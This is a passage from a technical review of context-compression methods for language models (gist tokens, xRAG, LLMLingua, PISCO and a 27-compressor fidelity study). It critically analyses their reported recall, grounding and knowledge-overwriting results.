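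However, the sentence about Mr. Tree may have survived compression and been harder to find. The question names the same person as the inserted sentence, so the model looks for either Jukes or Mr. Tree. Jukes's name leads to many gist tokens around the inserted fact, while Mr. Tree's leads to one place at most. Applying the reconstruction probe to the gist tokens for that sentence could show whether it was lost or only harder to find, but Deng and colleagues do not report this test. They also used only one off-topic name and one sentence pattern.

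### Overwriting or omission?

The results count only correct answers, so they do not show what the wrong answers were. The model may have answered that the text named no food for Mr. Tree, given a different food, or generated something about Jukes.

Knowledge overwriting in the strict sense is unlikely, because the model learned nothing in training about what Mr. Tree eats. To test for overwriting, researchers would have to insert a sentence that contradicts a fact the model learned in training, then check whether that fact appears in the answer.

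If the fact is missing from the memory, omission is the better description, but it can still lead to a false statement in the answer. Deng and colleagues used base models, which have not been trained as assistants and so have not been particularly trained to admit when they lack information. If asked for a food, such a model will probably name one anyway.

*LatentPress* (2026) gives examples, but no counts, of two kinds of failure. In some, a model working from compressed text declined to answer a question that it could answer from the full text. In others, it gave a short, well-formed answer with the wrong fact. *LatentPress* attributes only the wrong facts to lost information, though a refusal could also mean that the fact is gone. Mu and colleagues found a simple omission with their original gist tokens. The instruction listed categories including "Arts & Culture", but the model working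 from the compressed instruction chose "Culture", which was not on the list.

### Two changes to training

Deng and colleagues tried to make the gist tokens more precise with two additions to training. Fine-grained autoencoding makes each gist token responsible for restoring its own stretch of text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AE}} = -\frac{1}{N r}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\log P\big(x_{i,j} \mid g_i,\, x_{i,<j}\big).$$

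Here $N$ is the number of gist tokens, $r$ is the compression ratio, $g_i$ is a gist token and $x_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the stretch it covers. Training adds 0.1 times this loss to the usual next-token prediction loss.

The decoder for this task has only one layer. Earlier research found that weak decoders lead to better representations, probably because a strong decoder can fill gaps with likely words. The loss could then be low even if the gist token held only a vague version of the text. A weak decoder guesses less well, so the gist token has to supply more of the detail.

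Token importance estimation, the other addition, gives more weight to tokens that depend on earlier segments. It compares two predictions from the original, uncompressed model, one with the full context and one with only the current segment:

$$d_i = \min\left(\log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{full context})}{P(x_i \mid \text{current segment})},\; \gamma\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}.$$

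The weight $w_i$ sets how much token $x_i$ counts in the loss, and $\gamma$ caps this weight so that a few tokens don't dominate. If the full context raises the probability of a name from 5% to 50%, the name counts ten times as much as a token whose probability stays the same, unless the cap reduces its weight.

The published formula has this fraction inverted, which would give such a name less weight. This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text says that tokens that rely more on earlier context should receive more attention. Fang and colleagues, whose measure inspired the method, also put the full context in the numerator.

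The two additions helped synthetic recall considerably at 4x and hardly at all from 16x upwards:

| Training | 4x | 8x | 16x | 32x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| With autoencoding | 62.0 | 34.8 | 14.7 | 13.1 |
| With importance weights | 54.3 | 30.2 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| With both | 62.1 | 35.2 | 14.9 | 13.1 |

The combination closed about 40% of the gap to the original model's score of 93.9 at 4x compression, 12% at 8x and 1% at 16x. The boundary effect also shrank but did not disappear. On difficult reasoning tasks, autoencoding raised the score at a boundary from 41.3 to 47.8, while the same model without autoencoding scored about 61 in the middle of a segment. Autoencoding slowed training by 9.8%. Importance weights slowed it by 0.6% if the researchers computed them in advance, or by 26.3% if they computed them during training.

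Autoencoding alone gave almost all of the gain in recall at 4x. This makes sense because autoencoding rewards the model for keeping every token, whether or not later text depends on it. Importance weights help only when later text depends on an earlier fact. If a document mentions Mr. Tree once and never returns to him, no later token receives extra weight because of him. Autoencoding should therefore help more than importance weights with off-topic facts, but Deng and colleagues do not report repeating the Mr. Tree experiment with either addition.

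The gains in recall also depended on the length of the text. Deng and colleagues trained with inputs of 16,000 tokens and conclude that the compressed model still performs well on longer ones. At 32,000 tokens, its scores on questions about retrieved documents held up, but its synthetic recall at 4x compression fell from 62.1 to 34.9. The uncompressed model's recall fell only from 93.9 to 88.7.

In *UniGist*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later changed the training more fundamentally by removing segments. They argue that towards the end of a segment, a model can predict the next token from the uncompressed text nearby, so training does little to teach it to use gist tokens. UniGist trains on the whole sequence and lets each token attend to only about 128 uncompressed tokens before it, plus the gist tokens. This removed the boundary effect. At 4x, UniGist scored 91.3 on synthetic recall,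 against 97.4 for an uncompressed model with the same fine-tuning and 61.8 for an earlier system that also spreads gist tokens through segments. Most of the loss at 4x therefore came from how the earlier models learned, not from gist tokens themselves. UniGist's main recall results stop at 4x, so they do not cover the Mr. Tree gap, which appeared only at 8x and above.

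## xRAG: a whole document in one token

xRAG is a method that replaces a passage of about 180 tokens with a single token. It reuses a vector that a search system has already made for the passage and converts it into something a language model can read. On some general-knowledge questions, this works almost as well as giving the model the passage itself. But when researchers later asked the model to restore short texts from such tokens, most names, dates and numbers were missing.

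### From search vector to token

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for a document relevant to a question and adds it to the language model's prompt. The search often uses a retriever, a neural network that turns each document into one vector in advance. The retriever then turns the question into a vector and returns the document whose vector is most similar.

Training a retriever moves each question's vector towards that of the document that answers it and away from those of other documents. A document's vector therefore has to hold what distinguishes it from other documents, which is mostly its subject. An exact date matters only if it helps match a question with the right document.

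Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *xRAG*, nevertheless expected these vectors to hold almost as much information as the text, and cited earlier work on recovering texts from their vectors. They used Wikipedia, cut into 37 million passages. A small two-layer network, the bridge, maps a passage's vector $\mathbf{E}$ to a vector $\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{E})$ of the kind the language model takes as input. The prompt then contains this vector, as a single token, and the question. Training changes only the bridge, which is 0.46% of the size of the language model, Mistral-7B. The retriever and the language model stay frozen.

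The bridge first trains on two million passages. A prompt presents the token and asks for a paraphrase of it, but the loss rewards the original passage word for word. The second stage uses nearly a million examples, each with a text, a question or instruction $q$, and an answer $a$. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P\big(a_i \mid \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{E}), q, a_{<i}\big) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(a \mid D, q)\,\Big\|\,P(a \mid \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{E}), q)\Big).$$

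The first part rewards the correct answer. The second, weighted by $\alpha = 2$, measures how far the model's answer probabilities with the token differ from those with the full document $D$. Neither part rewards keeping details that the answer does not need.

Across six tasks, Mistral-7B averaged 36.5 without a document, 43.6 with the full passage and 42.5 with xRAG. Using xRAG took about 3.5 times less computation than using the full passage. Mixtral-8x7B scored slightly higher with xRAG (46.9) than with the full passage (46.2).

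### Robustness or missing evidence?

One token can beat the full text because retrieved documents sometimes mislead a model. Cheng and colleagues measured this with two rates. The resilience rate is the share of questions the model answers correctly without a document and still answers correctly with one. The boost rate is the share of wrong answers that the document corrects. On four sets of questions, Mistral-7B had these rates:

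| Input | Resilience | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 74.1% | 29.5% |
| xRAG | 82.3% | 22.2% |

The full passage corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. A compressor that passed on less of the document would produce the same pattern, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the second part of the loss raised resilience from 76.2% to 82.3% and boost from 20.8% to 22.2%.

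Cheng and colleagues also show a case where the retrieved document is misleading. Given the full text, the model produces an answer that is faithful to the document but false, while with xRAG it answers correctly from its parametric knowledge. They count this as robustness, but it is a failure of faithfulness. The same behaviour would produce a false answer if the document were right and the model's knowledge out of date. The resilience rate cannot distinguish these two cases; doing so requires tests with deliberately contradicted facts.

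### Task scores and the no-context control

In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) tested xRAG by measuring how well the model did its task, whether the source supported the claims in its answers, and how much of the source the model could restore from the token.

They compared xRAG with two other compressors, using Mistral-7B throughout. LLMLingua is a hard compressor that uses a small language model to find and delete words that add little information. In these tests it cut each text to about 350 tokens. PISCO is a soft compressor that produces eight vectors. Unlike xRAG, it also trains the decoder to read them. It is trained on answers that another model wrote with the documents in its context.

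| Task | No context | xRAG | LLMLingua | PISCO | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all ten paragraphs | 0.276 | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.318 | 0.664 |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 0.276 | 0.374 | 0.696 | 0.589 | 0.772 |
| TriviaQA | 0.590 | 0.691 | 0.727 | 0.738 | 0.773 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 0.834 | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.861 | 0.869 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | – | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.834 |
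| School mathematics with worked examples | 0.440 | 0.336 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.477 |

The scores for QuAC and the summaries are BERTScores, and the other scores are exact match. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one paragraph. With all ten paragraphs compressed into one token, xRAG scored barely higher than a model given no text.

TriviaQA looks much better, since xRAG kept 89% of the full-text score. But the model reached 76% of that score without any text, because it already knew many of the answers. Deng and colleagues' study of gist tokens lacked this no-context control. Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *Simple Context Compression*, build it into a formula:

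$$\text{share of benefit kept} = \frac{M_{\text{compressed}} - M_{\text{no context}}}{M_{\text{full text}} - M_{\text{no context}}},$$

where each $M$ is a task score. For TriviaQA this gives $(0.691 - 0.590)/(0.773 - 0.590)$, or 55%. For HotpotQA it gives 5% with all ten paragraphs and 20% with only the relevant ones.

A token that only identifies the subject can help a model produce an answer it partly learned in training, so even the 55% does not mean that 55% of the facts survived. Łajewska and colleagues found that the model could sometimes name the main subject of a compressed text while losing its dates and numbers, and they connect this with the good result on TriviaQA.

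Input length explains part of the loss. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested xRAG with passages of about 180 tokens, and applying the same formula to their figures gives 99% for TriviaQA and 60% for HotpotQA. The prompts in the later study averaged 840 words for TriviaQA and 1,515 for HotpotQA. The 5% therefore reflects xRAG's performance when it compresses ten paragraphs into one token, and is weak evidence of how it handles the short passages it was built for.

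Compression can also do active harm. The mathematics prompts contained worked examples, and the model solved fewer problems with compressed examples than with none.

### Claims without support

To measure grounding, Łajewska and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, split each answer into claims. It then compared each claim with the source, ten sentences at a time, and kept the claim's best score. An answer's grounding score is the average of its claims' scores.

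| Task | Full text | xRAG | LLMLingua | PISCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Questions in a conversation | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, all ten paragraphs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| School mathematics | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

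A summary can score high on similarity even when it is poorly grounded. With xRAG, the summaries' BERTScore fell only from 0.834 to 0.803, but their grounding fell from 0.97 to 0.39. The papers average about 5,800 words, so a single token may convey little more than the topic, from which the model can still write a plausible abstract. Even the first claim, which usually states the main point, scored only 0.36 for grounding, compared with 1.00 in summaries written from the full text.

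The grounding score can miss support for a claim that combines facts from distant parts of a document, because the support must come from a single stretch of ten sentences. This may be one reason why answers from the full text score well below 1 on several tasks. The score also credits a claim that the model knew from training if the source also contains it, which probably helps xRAG on TriviaQA.

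LLMLingua's answers were better grounded than xRAG's on four of the six tasks, as one would expect from a method that keeps words from the source. The two were about equal on TriviaQA, and LLMLingua did worse on HotpotQA with all ten paragraphs, scoring 0.45 against xRAG's 0.52. LLMLingua cut the average prompt in that test from 1,515 words to 388. Deleting that many words can leave a name beside a verb from another sentence, and the model may then join them into a claim that is not in the source. The published scores are not enough to tell whether this caused the lower result.

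LLMLingua's best result calls for similar caution. When prompts contained only the relevant HotpotQA paragraphs, LLMLingua matched the full text on grounding and came close on exact match, but it shortened the average prompt only from 341 words to 312, whereas xRAG shortened the same prompts to 65.

### What a poor reconstruction proves

For the third measure, Łajewska and colleagues asked the model to restore 450 texts from their xRAG tokens. The texts were one, five or ten sentences long and had not been used in training. The average BERTScore was 0.66, and about 28% of the named entities (people, places, organisations, dates and numbers) reappeared in the restored texts. Places reappeared most often, at 39%, and dates least often, at 22%.

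The restorations replaced some lost details with false ones. One source sentence begins "In May 1983, she married Nikos Karvelas, a composer", but the restoration changes the date to May 1985 and calls Karvelas "a composer and lyricist". Another source describes radio commercials that the motel chain Motel 6 has run since 1986, with the voice of the writer Tom Bodett and the line about leaving the light on. The restoration keeps the chain and the line but omits Bodett and dates the chain's use of the line to 1962. Motel 6 opened in 1962, so the model may have supplied a date it already associated with the name. That would be knowledge overwriting, though one example is not enough to establish it.

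PISCO's restorations had a high similarity score (a BERTScore of 0.89) but contained only 49% of the entities, such as names and figures. The entity count can also overstate faithfulness, because it checks only whether an entity appears. If a restoration swapped Arle and Brook, the two villages in the fire engine example, the count would still be perfect.

When a fact is missing, the vector may not contain it, or may contain it in a form that the model cannot put into words. The results give some reason to suspect the second. Restorations from xRAG tokens varied widely with the prompt, although a prompt cannot change what a token holds. xRAG also restored single sentences less well (a BERTScore of 0.57) than passages of five sentences (0.72), even though a single sentence has less to store. The bridge had been trained mostly on longer passages, which may explain the gap.

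### Training on finer pieces of text

Łajewska and colleagues then retrained the bridge on smaller pieces of text. In one version, they trained it first to restore single sentences and then on answering from texts with one token per sentence. A second version added a step in between, training the bridge to restore longer passages with one token per sentence. They added this step because the original xRAG could not use several tokens together. Its exact match score on HotpotQA fell from 0.297 to 0.055 when it received one token per sentence instead of one for the whole text.

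The version with the extra step restored much more. For texts with one token per sentence, the share of entities that survived rose from 13% to about 50%. For texts with a single token, the average across the five entity types on the study's poster rose from 25% to 39%. On single sentences, BERTScore rose from 0.53 to 0.85.

The retriever stayed frozen, so its vector for a given sentence was the same before and after. The original bridge had evidently failed to pass on much of what those vectors held. A poor reconstruction therefore shows only that a particular bridge and decoder cannot restore a fact when prompted, and the vector may still contain the fact. The result may be the same for a user either way, but the remedy is different, because a better bridge can recover a fact that the vector contains but not one that the retriever dropped.

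Better restoration did not reliably lead to better answers:

| Measure | Original training | Single sentences | With the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs, one token per text | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.406 |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs, one token per sentence | 0.174 | 0.423 | 0.462 |
| TriviaQA, one token per text | 0.696 | 0.712 | 0.685 |
| Grounding of summaries, one token per text | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
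| School mathematics, one token per text | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.111 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 23% in task performance. This is the rise from 0.375 to 0.462 on a task where the full text scored about 0.77. Among the versions that used one token per text, the one that restored the most entities gave the least grounded answers and did worst at mathematics.

The improved restorations contain errors that are harder to spot. One source text gives a population of 1,871 at the 2010 census and then describes the Flathead Valley in Montana. The version trained on single sentences kept the number but not the valley. The version with the extra step restored both parts in fluent prose, but gave the population as 1,870 and added that the valley was the largest in the region.

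PISCO gained more from finer compression. Its exact match on HotpotQA rose from 0.318 with eight vectors for all ten paragraphs to 0.512 with eight vectors per paragraph. The second setup uses ten times as many vectors, but the gain also suggests that training the decoder helps it combine information from several vectors.

### Predicting when the token will fail

A system could get some of these answers right if it could detect in advance which questions a compressed document can't answer. In *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026) use the term token overflow for cases where the compressed text no longer holds enough information to answer a given question. They count a question as overflow if the model answers it correctly from the full text but wrongly from the compressed text.

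The test's name is imprecise. The test counts a wrong answer even when the token contains the fact but the model fails to use it, and it misses cases where the token has lost the fact but the model knows the answer from training.

Belikova and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict overflow in xRAG on questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

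| What the probe receives | TriviaQA | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, predictability and redundancy of the text | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.541 |
| Statistics on how evenly the token's values spread | 0.568 | 0.529 | 0.533 |
| Document vectors | 0.687 | 0.662 | 0.653 |
| Document and question vectors | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.720 |

The best of these probes averages 0.72 and works before the language model runs. Probes that read the model's internal states afterwards did about equally well, so most of the detectable signal is present as soon as the bridge has produced the token, and a linear probe is enough to detect it.

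Belikova and colleagues conclude that overflow depends on how well the token's content matches the information needed to answer the question. This is plausible, since a token that identifies the right town may be enough to answer one question but not another about the town's population. But the question could also help a probe simply because some questions are easy to answer from parametric knowledge, and the probe could learn to recognise them without considering the document. The published comparison does not test this, because it has no probe that receives only the question.

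A probe with an AUC of 0.72 would be a weak safeguard. Suppose the model can answer 1,000 questions from the full text but gets 300 of them wrong from xRAG tokens. If the probe's scores for failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 240 of the 300 failures also flags about 355 of the 700 successes. The system would have to go back to the full text for almost 600 questions and would lose most of the saving from compression. Of the 405 answers it let through, 60 would still be wrong, which is about 15%, compared with 30% without the probe. A stricter threshold that flags only 70 successes would catch just under 100 failures.

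Belikova and colleagues warn that the accuracy is too low for safe use and that a mistaken prediction could make people trust a wrong answer. The best probe also needs the question, so a system can use it to decide whether to fetch the full text when a question arrives, but not to check a compressed document in advance. The system therefore has to keep the original.

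## Contradicted facts and changed relations across 27 compressors

With support from Baidu's AI Search Team, Guo and colleagues tested compressors of many sizes on texts that contradict what a model learned in training, which none of the tests described so far had done. The largest compressors were the least faithful, a result the researchers call the "Size-Fidelity Paradox". At 16x compression, going from a Llama compressor with three billion weights to one with 90 billion raised BLEU from 0.81 to 0.86, but lowered accuracy on contradicted facts from 0.82 to 0.65 and on relations from 0.83 to 0.60. The drop in accuracy is large and occurs in two model families, but the published controls don't show how much of it is due to size itself.

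### Nine compressors and one decoder

Guo and colleagues trained nine models as compressors, each at 4x, 16x and 64x, which makes 27 setups. Five are Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 32 billion weights. The other four are Llama 3.2 models from Meta, with 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion. The 11B and 90B Llama models also process images, so the researchers removed the parts that do this.

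The compressors trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, with the two-part loss that rewards restoring a segment and predicting the next. Training changed each compressor and a small converter that fits its vectors to the decoder. The decoder, a Llama model with eight billion weights, stayed frozen. Since every compressor feeds the same decoder, any difference between two compressors' results must come from the compressors themselves or from how well the training suited them.

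### Questions about facts and relations

The test for knowledge overwriting uses two existing collections, FaithEval and ConflictQA. FaithEval contains contexts that conflict with common knowledge, and its paper's title gives the example of a moon made of marshmallows. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) says these conflicts arise from chains of reasoning that lead to unexpected conclusions, not from single false statements. For ConflictQA, Xie and colleagues first recorded a model's own answers and then produced passages that support different ones. In Guo and colleagues' version, each context has one question, the answer given in the context, and a set of plausible answers based on ordinary knowledge. If a text mentions a white strawberry, "white" is correct and "red" is one of the alternatives.

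For semantic drift, a language model wrote 20 questions about each passage. Fifteen have an answer that appears word for word in the passage, with at least four answers from each third of it. The other five have no answer in the passage, which tests whether the restored text contains invented details. The questions fall into seven types:

| Type | What the question asks for |
|---|---|
| Main topic | The central subject of the passage |
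| Entity list | Several items that the passage names together |
| Exact predicate | The precise verb or phrase that links two things |
| Relation anchor | A stated reason, cause or contrast |
| Coreference link | What a word such as "it" or "these" refers to |
| Role binding | Who did something, or to whom |
| Modifier scope | A qualifier that limits a statement |

Two sentences from the paper can illustrate the last two types. For "The doctor called the nurse after the patient fainted", a role-binding question could be "Who called the nurse?" A restoration that swaps the doctor and the nurse would give the wrong answer. For a sentence saying that a drug reduced tumour growth in mice, a modifier-scope question could be "In which animals did the drug reduce tumour growth?" If the restoration drops "in mice", the sentence still reads well but makes a much broader claim.

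The test covers 449 passages from FineWeb, with 8,980 questions, and 598 passages from FaithEval, with 11,960 questions. The decoder first restores each passage from its memory tokens, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the source's wording after standard clean-up.

### The fall comes at the largest sizes

These are the results at 16x. The column for contradicted facts averages FaithEval and ConflictQA, and the column for relations averages the two sets of passages.

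| Compressor | BLEU | Contradicted facts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 1B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 11B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama 90B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Size makes little difference up to 4B. The Qwen scores drop sharply only at 32B, and the Llama scores drop sharply between 3B and 11B. Unlike the Qwen models, the Llama models also change between those two sizes from text-only to built for both text and images, so something besides size may contribute to their drop.

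At 4x the pattern is similar but the fall is smaller. The 32B Qwen compressor scores 0.74 on contradicted facts and 0.69 on relations, while the 4B one scores 0.84 and 0.83. At 64x, restoration mostly fails, with BLEU between 0.17 and 0.33, and the smallest compressors also do badly. Accuracy on relations is 0.35 for Qwen 0.6B, 0.44 for 4B and 8B, and 0.31 for 32B. Medium-sized compressors therefore clearly outperform small ones only at 64x.

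Overlap does not always rise with size either. At 16x, the Llama scores rise only from 3B onwards, and the 32B Qwen compressor has a slightly lower BLEU than the 4B one. Guo and colleagues report no error bars. With this many passages, sampling could move a relation score by a point or two, so the small differences in the table mean little. A fall of 17 points is much too large to come from sampling. It is unknown how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the same compressor again.

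The fall on relations is also similar across question types. On FineWeb passages at 16x, the 90B Llama compressor scores 14 to 22 points below the 3B one on all seven types. The gap is 19 points for role binding and 18 for questions about the main topic. Semantic drift should change the details and leave the topic intact, so drift alone does not explain these results. Some of the restored passages may be poor in general.

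### A BLEU of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.59

The 90B Llama compressor at 4x has the oddest pair of results. It scores 0.97 BLEU on FineWeb text but only 0.59 on relation questions about FineWeb passages. Guo and colleagues attribute such gaps to reconstruction scores that don't measure damage to relations. That is true of a single swap, as the fire engine example showed, but this gap is too large to explain that way.

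A 256-token segment contains about 200 words. Each isolated wrong word lowers BLEU by roughly 0.0125, so a score of 0.97 corresponds to two or three wrong words. An accuracy of 0.59 on 20 questions means about eight wrong answers, which two or three wrong words could hardly cause, since the answers have to come from all parts of the passage. Longer passages would contain more wrong words, but the mismatch also appears in a comparison with the 4B Qwen compressor. Its BLEU is lower, at 0.94, which implies about twice as many wrong words, yet it answers 87% of the same questions correctly.

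The most likely explanation is that the two scores are measured on different texts. BLEU is averaged over ordinary FineWeb text, while the questions cover only passages that passed a difficulty filter. If a large compressor restores most passages almost perfectly and a few very badly, its average BLEU stays high, but the badly restored passages can make up much of the question set. This would also explain why accuracy falls on main-topic questions. Computing BLEU on the question passages would show whether this explanation is right.

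Exact match may add to the gap because it counts harmless paraphrases as errors and, according to Guo and colleagues, larger compressors paraphrase more. But frequent paraphrasing would also lower BLEU, so paraphrasing cannot be the main reason for the gap.

### Models also contradict text they can read in full

Guo and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy with uncompressed contexts. This omission matters most for contradicted facts, because language models often answer from what they learned in training even when given the full text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* measured this by replacing key names in contexts with other names of the same type. Qwen3-8B answered 71% of questions correctly with the original contexts and 56% with the altered ones. Accuracy fell further for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

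The same study gives exact-match scores for three models on uncompressed text, including FaithEval and ConFiQA, another collection of contexts with contradicted facts:

| Model | FaithEval | ConFiQA, simple questions | ConFiQA, several contradictions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 49.0% | 22.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 64.2% | 50.2% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.7% | 44.0% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

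These figures overstate how often models ignore the text. Exact-match scores are also below 50% on SQuAD, whose passages contain no planted contradictions, because the models answer freely and often word a correct answer differently. On FaithEval, Qwen3-8B scores 23.8 on exact match but 55.5 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Subtracting Guo and colleagues' scores from these would not measure the effect of compression, for the same reason. Their FaithEval scores at 16x compression run from 0.55 to 0.75, mostly higher than the ones in this table, which must reflect a different way of asking or scoring.

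The uncompressed results show that a model can answer wrongly even when the right answer is in the text. When the researchers changed only the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's score on ConFiQA contexts with several contradictions rose from 22.5% to 57.3%. A decoder can make the same mistake when it reads a faithful restoration of a contradicted fact, and evaluators would then wrongly attribute the error to the compressor.

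However, ordinary knowledge conflict does not easily explain the effect of compressor size. Every row uses the same decoder, so its preference for familiar facts should lower all the scores, not only those of the largest compressors. The missing baseline hides only the loss common to all sizes. For example, the 3B Llama compressor gets 18% of the contradicted facts wrong at 16x, and some of those errors might occur with the full text too.

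It is harder to establish whether the large compressors *overwrite* facts, or replace them with familiar ones. If overwriting were a special weakness of large compressors, their accuracy should fall more on contradicted facts than on other content. It falls by 17 points on contradicted facts but by 23 points on relations, where a model's knowledge usually favours neither answer. The published scores count only correct answers, although the test lists familiar alternatives for each question. The share of wrong answers that match this list would be much better evidence, particularly alongside a control with contexts that agree with common knowledge.

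A small compressor may also have fewer conflicts between the text and what it learned in training. A model with 0.6 billion weights stores fewer facts than one with 90 billion, so a sentence that contradicts a fact stored in the large model may contradict nothing in the small one. This would help users who need faithful text, but a better training method might give a large compressor the same benefit.

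### The filter enlarges the gaps

Guo and colleagues removed easy items from both tests to focus on cases likely to expose failures. They compressed every context at 16x with all five Qwen compressors. They kept a contradicted fact only if at least one of the five got it wrong, and a passage with relation questions only if at least one scored 0.8 or less on the passage's 20 questions.

The filter does not change which Qwen compressor does best on contradicted facts at 16x, because it removes only questions that all five answered correctly. But it enlarges the differences between them. If a share $r$ of the questions remains, then

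$$\text{gap after filtering} = \frac{\text{gap before filtering}}{r}.$$

Suppose one compressor answers 95% of all questions correctly and another 90%, and the filter removes 80% of the questions but none that either compressor gets wrong. Their scores on the remaining questions are then 75% and 50%, so a gap of five points becomes 25. The tests can therefore be used to rank compressors, but not to estimate how often a large compressor changes a fact in ordinary text.

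The Llama results are a partial safeguard, because the gap is just as large for Llama compressors even though none of them took part in the filtering. But large models from both families might fail on the same items, in which case the 32B Qwen compressor's failures would have filled the test with items that are also hard for the 90B Llama compressor.

### One training recipe for every size

All nine compressors trained with the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.0001 and a single pass over the data. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it for larger models. Touvron and colleagues, for example, halved it for the two largest of the original Llama models. A rate that suits a 3B compressor could damage a 90B one, and the damage would look like an effect of size. It is also unclear how much text each step used, because the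 paper gives a batch size of 512 examples but lists factors that multiply to 128.

Training settings can matter as much as size here. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) tried three learning rates in one training stage of a 16x compressor. The score on RULER, a set of synthetic tests that mostly involve finding details hidden in a long text, rose from 62.3 at the lowest rate to 71.6 at the highest.

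Guo and colleagues answer part of this objection. Different sizes might need a different balance between restoring the current segment and predicting the next one, so they varied the weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{restore}}.$$

The balanced setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, which the main experiments use, gave the best results. For the 0.6B compressor at 4x, accuracy on relations in FineWeb passages was 0.83 at this setting, 0.77 when $\lambda$ was 0.1 and 0.74 when it was 0.9. Guo and colleagues conclude that the conflict between scale and fidelity does not come from using one loss mixture for all sizes. But the table covers only the 0.6B and 4B compressors, which were already about equally faithful. It omits the 32B and 90B compressors, the ones that might need a different balance. Guo and colleagues also did not vary the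 learning rate in these checks.

The choice of checkpoint could also have affected the results. The researchers saved the compressor at intervals during training and kept the version with the lowest restoration loss on held-out text. That loss is a poor measure of whether individual facts are preserved, so an earlier or later version of a large compressor might have kept more of them.

### Other decoders and another corpus

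A large compressor might also produce vectors that a smaller decoder cannot read properly. To test this, Guo and colleagues paired the 32B Qwen compressor with three decoders at 16x, and they also paired the 4B compressor with a decoder of its own size. Adding the result for the 4B compressor with the usual Llama decoder gives this comparison:

| Compressor | Decoder | ConflictQA | Relations in FineWeb passages |
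|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | Qwen 4B | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 4B | Llama 8B | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen 4B | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The 32B compressor remains behind even with a decoder of its own size, and Guo and colleagues conclude that a weak decoder is not the main cause. This is their best reply to the objections. The decoder still matters, though. Replacing the Llama decoder with the 4B Qwen decoder lowers the 4B compressor's relations score by 19 points and narrows its lead over the 32B compressor from 25 points to 11. The table does not include the 4B compressor with the 32B decoder, so the matched 32B pair has no direct comparison.

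All these decoders were frozen. In early experiments, Li and colleagues found that compressors did substantially worse with frozen decoders than when the decoder was also trained. *No Mean Feat* (2025) also reports a considerable loss from freezing the decoder. A decoder trained on a large compressor's vectors might recover more of the source, but Guo and colleagues did not try this.

They repeated the experiment with other training text, about 21 billion tokens of abstracts from scientific papers. At 16x, the 8B Qwen compressor scored three to six points below the 4B one on all four sets of questions. On ConflictQA, the scores were 0.77 for 0.6B, 0.82 for 4B and 0.79 for 8B. The 8B compressor scored higher than the 0.6B one on every set, so a medium size did best here, not the smallest. The largest compressor in this check was 8B, which is below the size at which the main Qwen results fall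 sharply.

### Effects on ordinary tasks

Guo and colleagues also tested the Qwen compressors at 4x on tasks with no planted contradictions. MuSiQue questions require facts from several passages, and QASPER questions are about scientific papers. Here the researchers did report scores with the full text and with none. The figures are F1 scores:

| Input | MuSiQue | QASPER |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 9.1 | 13.3 |
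| Full text | 33.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 24.1 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 22.7 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 4B | 20.8 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 8B | 16.9 | 24.4 |
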